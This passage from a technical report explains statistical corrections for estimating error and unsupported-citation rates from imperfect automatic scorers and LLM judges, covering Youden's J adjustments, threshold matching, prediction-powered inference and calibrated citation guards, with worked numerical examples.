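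Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can reverse a comparison. The denominator of the formula is Youden's J, a standard measure of a test's quality that equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. A scorer with a balanced accuracy of 60%, which is typical on ExpertQA, has a J of 0.2, so the correction multiplies any error in the numerator by five.

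In Fiedler's example, two language models answered biology exam questions, and Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (J of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38). Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Adjusted counts with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates for each model, the result was no longer falsely certain, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends measuring J on each system before comparing them, which requires much of the labelling that a shared correction was meant to avoid.

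### Moving the threshold

If the scorer outputs a number, a developer can instead set the threshold so that the scorer flags the same share of claims as people called unsupported. The scorer still makes mistakes, but its misses and false alarms cancel. Godbole and Jia tested this on RAGTruth too, again setting the threshold on one system and applying it to the other five. The table gives the average error in the estimated rate, in percentage points, over all six choices of calibration system.

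| RAGTruth subset | No correction | Adjusted counts | Threshold set to match the error rate | Threshold set for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to web searches | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Texts from business data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Matching the error rate improved the estimates on all four subsets, but choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, the measure most benchmarks use to rank scorers, made them worse on all four.

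Balanced accuracy gives the rare unsupported claims as much weight as all the supported ones together. Suppose 5% of claims are unsupported. A scorer that detects half of them and wrongly flags 2% of supported claims has a balanced accuracy of 74%, and it flags 4.4% of all claims, close to the true 5%. With a stricter threshold, it might detect 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flag 20% of supported ones. Its balanced accuracy would rise to 85%, but it would flag 23.5% of all claims.

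A matched threshold gives accurate estimates only for systems with about the same error rate as the calibration system. For example, a scorer with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 20% of claims when 20% are unsupported, but 12.5% when 5% are unsupported and 30% when 40% are. It therefore overestimates low error rates and underestimates high ones. This may partly explain why, on the business texts, the worst of the five estimates was still off by 13 points on average.

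### Combining many scores with a few expert labels

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids the problem of carrying error rates from one system to another, because the labels come from the system under test. Suppose the scorer flags 22% of 10,000 claims from a system. Experts then label another 200 claims, drawn at random from the same system, and find 38 of them unsupported (19%). The scorer flags 42 of those 200 (21%), two points more than the experts, so the estimate is 22% − 2%, or 20%. In general,

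estimate = scorer's rate on the many claims + (experts' rate on the sample − scorer's rate on the sample)

Over repeated random samples, the scorer's two rates are equal on average and cancel, leaving the experts' rate, so the estimate is unbiased even if the scorer is very lenient or very strict. A later version multiplies both of the scorer's rates by a weight. A useless scorer gets a weight near zero, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the expert labels.

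Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, illustrate the benefit of combining human labels with automatic verdicts, using an invented question-answering system that gives an acceptable answer 73.3% of the time. With 100 human labels alone, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 82%. With 5,000 automatic verdicts alone, the interval is much narrower, but it centres on 70% and nearly excludes the true value. Combining the two gives an interval that contains the true value and is narrower than the one from human labels alone.

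The gain depends on how closely the scorer's verdicts match the experts'. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that when automatic scores are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the scores and the experts' labels. The scorer in the 22% example has a correlation of about 0.58 with the experts, so it saves roughly a third of the labels. With 200 expert labels, adding the scorer reduces the margin of error from 5.5 points to 4.5.

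A weak scorer saves very few expert labels. Suppose 20% of claims are unsupported, and a scorer correctly classifies 60% of the supported claims and 60% of the unsupported ones, much like the leading systems on ExpertQA. Its correlation with the experts is then about 0.16, so it saves less than 3% of the labels. Prediction-powered inference would still correct for the scorer's bias, but 200 expert labels combined with the scorer would give an estimate only about as precise as 205 labels alone.

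Gao and colleagues tested the method on six machine-translation datasets, with 20 to 200 human-scored inputs and 800 without human scores. One LLM-based metric, used alone, gave 95% intervals that contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined human and metric scores contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. With very small samples, the usual significance test gave false positives too often, and a test based on random reshuffling was safer. They also found that it is nearly always more efficient to compare two systems on the same inputs.

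Translation metrics may follow human scores more closely than factuality scorers follow experts, so the savings may not carry over to factuality scoring. When a scorer is much better on some kinds of claim than on others, *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) gets narrower confidence intervals by making the correction separately for each kind. This could suit ExpertQA, where the scorers do far better on retrieve-and-read answers than on post-hoc ones.

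### Limiting the bad citations that get through

A corrected total does not show which citations an editor should check. Goo, Kim and colleagues propose a method for finding them in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (July 2026). They begin with the same problem that Godbole and Jia found. When five scorers checked the same AI-written answers to scientific questions, the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the scorer. Of the citations that one scorer flagged, another accepted between 60% and 80%.

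Much of the disagreement between scorers comes from their different thresholds. On 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages, three of the scorers had similar AUROCs, from 0.87 to 0.90, but at their usual thresholds they accepted 90%, 46% and 25% of the supported claims. Goo and colleagues therefore argue that an unsupported-citation rate means little unless the scorer is named, and that researchers should anchor the rate to human-labelled "gold" items.

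An imperfect scorer can still flag unsupported citations at a guaranteed rate if its threshold is set from citations that people have labelled unsupported. The scores of these labelled citations are sorted from lowest to highest. With 99 citations and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th score. A new unsupported citation of the same kind is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions among them, so it has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below the threshold, however accurate the scorer is. A person then checks every citation that scores in that range.

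The guarantee assumes that new bad citations resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues calibrated the guard on questions about research papers, using other passages from the same paper as examples of bad citations. The guard met its targets of 90%, 94% and 98% on held-out examples of that kind, but such passages are often easy to reject. The threshold meant to catch 90% of bad citations caught only 37% when the passage was on the right topic but people had labelled the claim unsupported by it. Goo and colleagues recommend recalibrating on bad citations from the system that will use the guard, which restores the guarantee but sends more citations to a human reviewer.

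The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, so a guard that flagged everything would satisfy it. With the easy calibration, only 3% to 6% of the citations from two research assistants needed checking. Far more would need checking on claims like ExpertQA's. If the best fine-tuned scorer has an AUROC of about 0.67 there, the same bell-curve approximation implies that catching 90% of unsupported claims would mean flagging about three-quarters of the supported ones, so experts would still have to read most of the claims.

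### What else could the labels buy?

If 20% of claims are unsupported, a sample of 200 expert labels will include about 40 unsupported claims. That is enough to choose a threshold or to set up a guard with a 90% target. It is a little small for adjusted counts, because a detection rate estimated from 40 claims has a margin of error of about 14 points. With prediction-powered inference, the same 200 labels give an unbiased estimate of one system's error rate, to within about five points. They are probably too few for fine-tuning to help much on ExpertQA's claims, where training on AttributionBench's thousands of labels added only about four points of balanced accuracy.

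Labels used for fine-tuning remain useful when the system changes, but a prediction-powered estimate needs a new labelled sample for each system. A developer who tested 22 versions with 200 labels each would use 4,400, about as many as ExpertQA contributed to AttributionBench's training set. A better scorer also reduces the number of labels needed for every later estimate. If 20% of claims are unsupported, the TRUE model's error rates before and after fine-tuning imply that the share of labels it could save rises from 9% to 31% on the search-engine claims, but only from under 1% to about 2% on ExpertQA. The labels saved would therefore make up for those used in fine-tuning if the claims resemble the search-engine ones, but hardly if they resemble ExpertQA's.

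Developers can divide their labels between fine-tuning the scorer and estimating a correction for its errors, but they can't use the same labels for both. A fine-tuned model fits its training examples better than new ones, so a correction based on those examples would be too small.

The closest experiment on how to divide human labels between fine-tuning and correction comes from opinion and health surveys. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used language models to predict people's answers. With 1,000 human responses about diet, their estimate of average calorie intake was most accurate when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for a prediction-powered correction. In a separate test on three survey questions, fine-tuned models were off by 35% on average without a correction and by 3% with one based on 100 responses. After correction,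 the estimates from fine-tuned models were only about 2% more efficient than estimates from the 100 human responses alone.

Predicting someone's diet is very different from checking a citation, so the best division of labels may be different too. None of the attribution or factuality studies described here uses a fixed set of expert labels to compare fine-tuning, a new threshold and a prediction-powered correction on the same systems. Godbole and Jia tested their corrections with one scorer on one dataset, whose labels did not come from specialists, and they did not test prediction-powered inference. Hofer and colleagues suggest using some of the labels to recalibrate the scorer before the correction, but leave this for later work.

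A fair test on ExpertQA would also need more than one expert per claim, because corrected error rates and fine-tuned models both depend on how lenient the labelling experts were.
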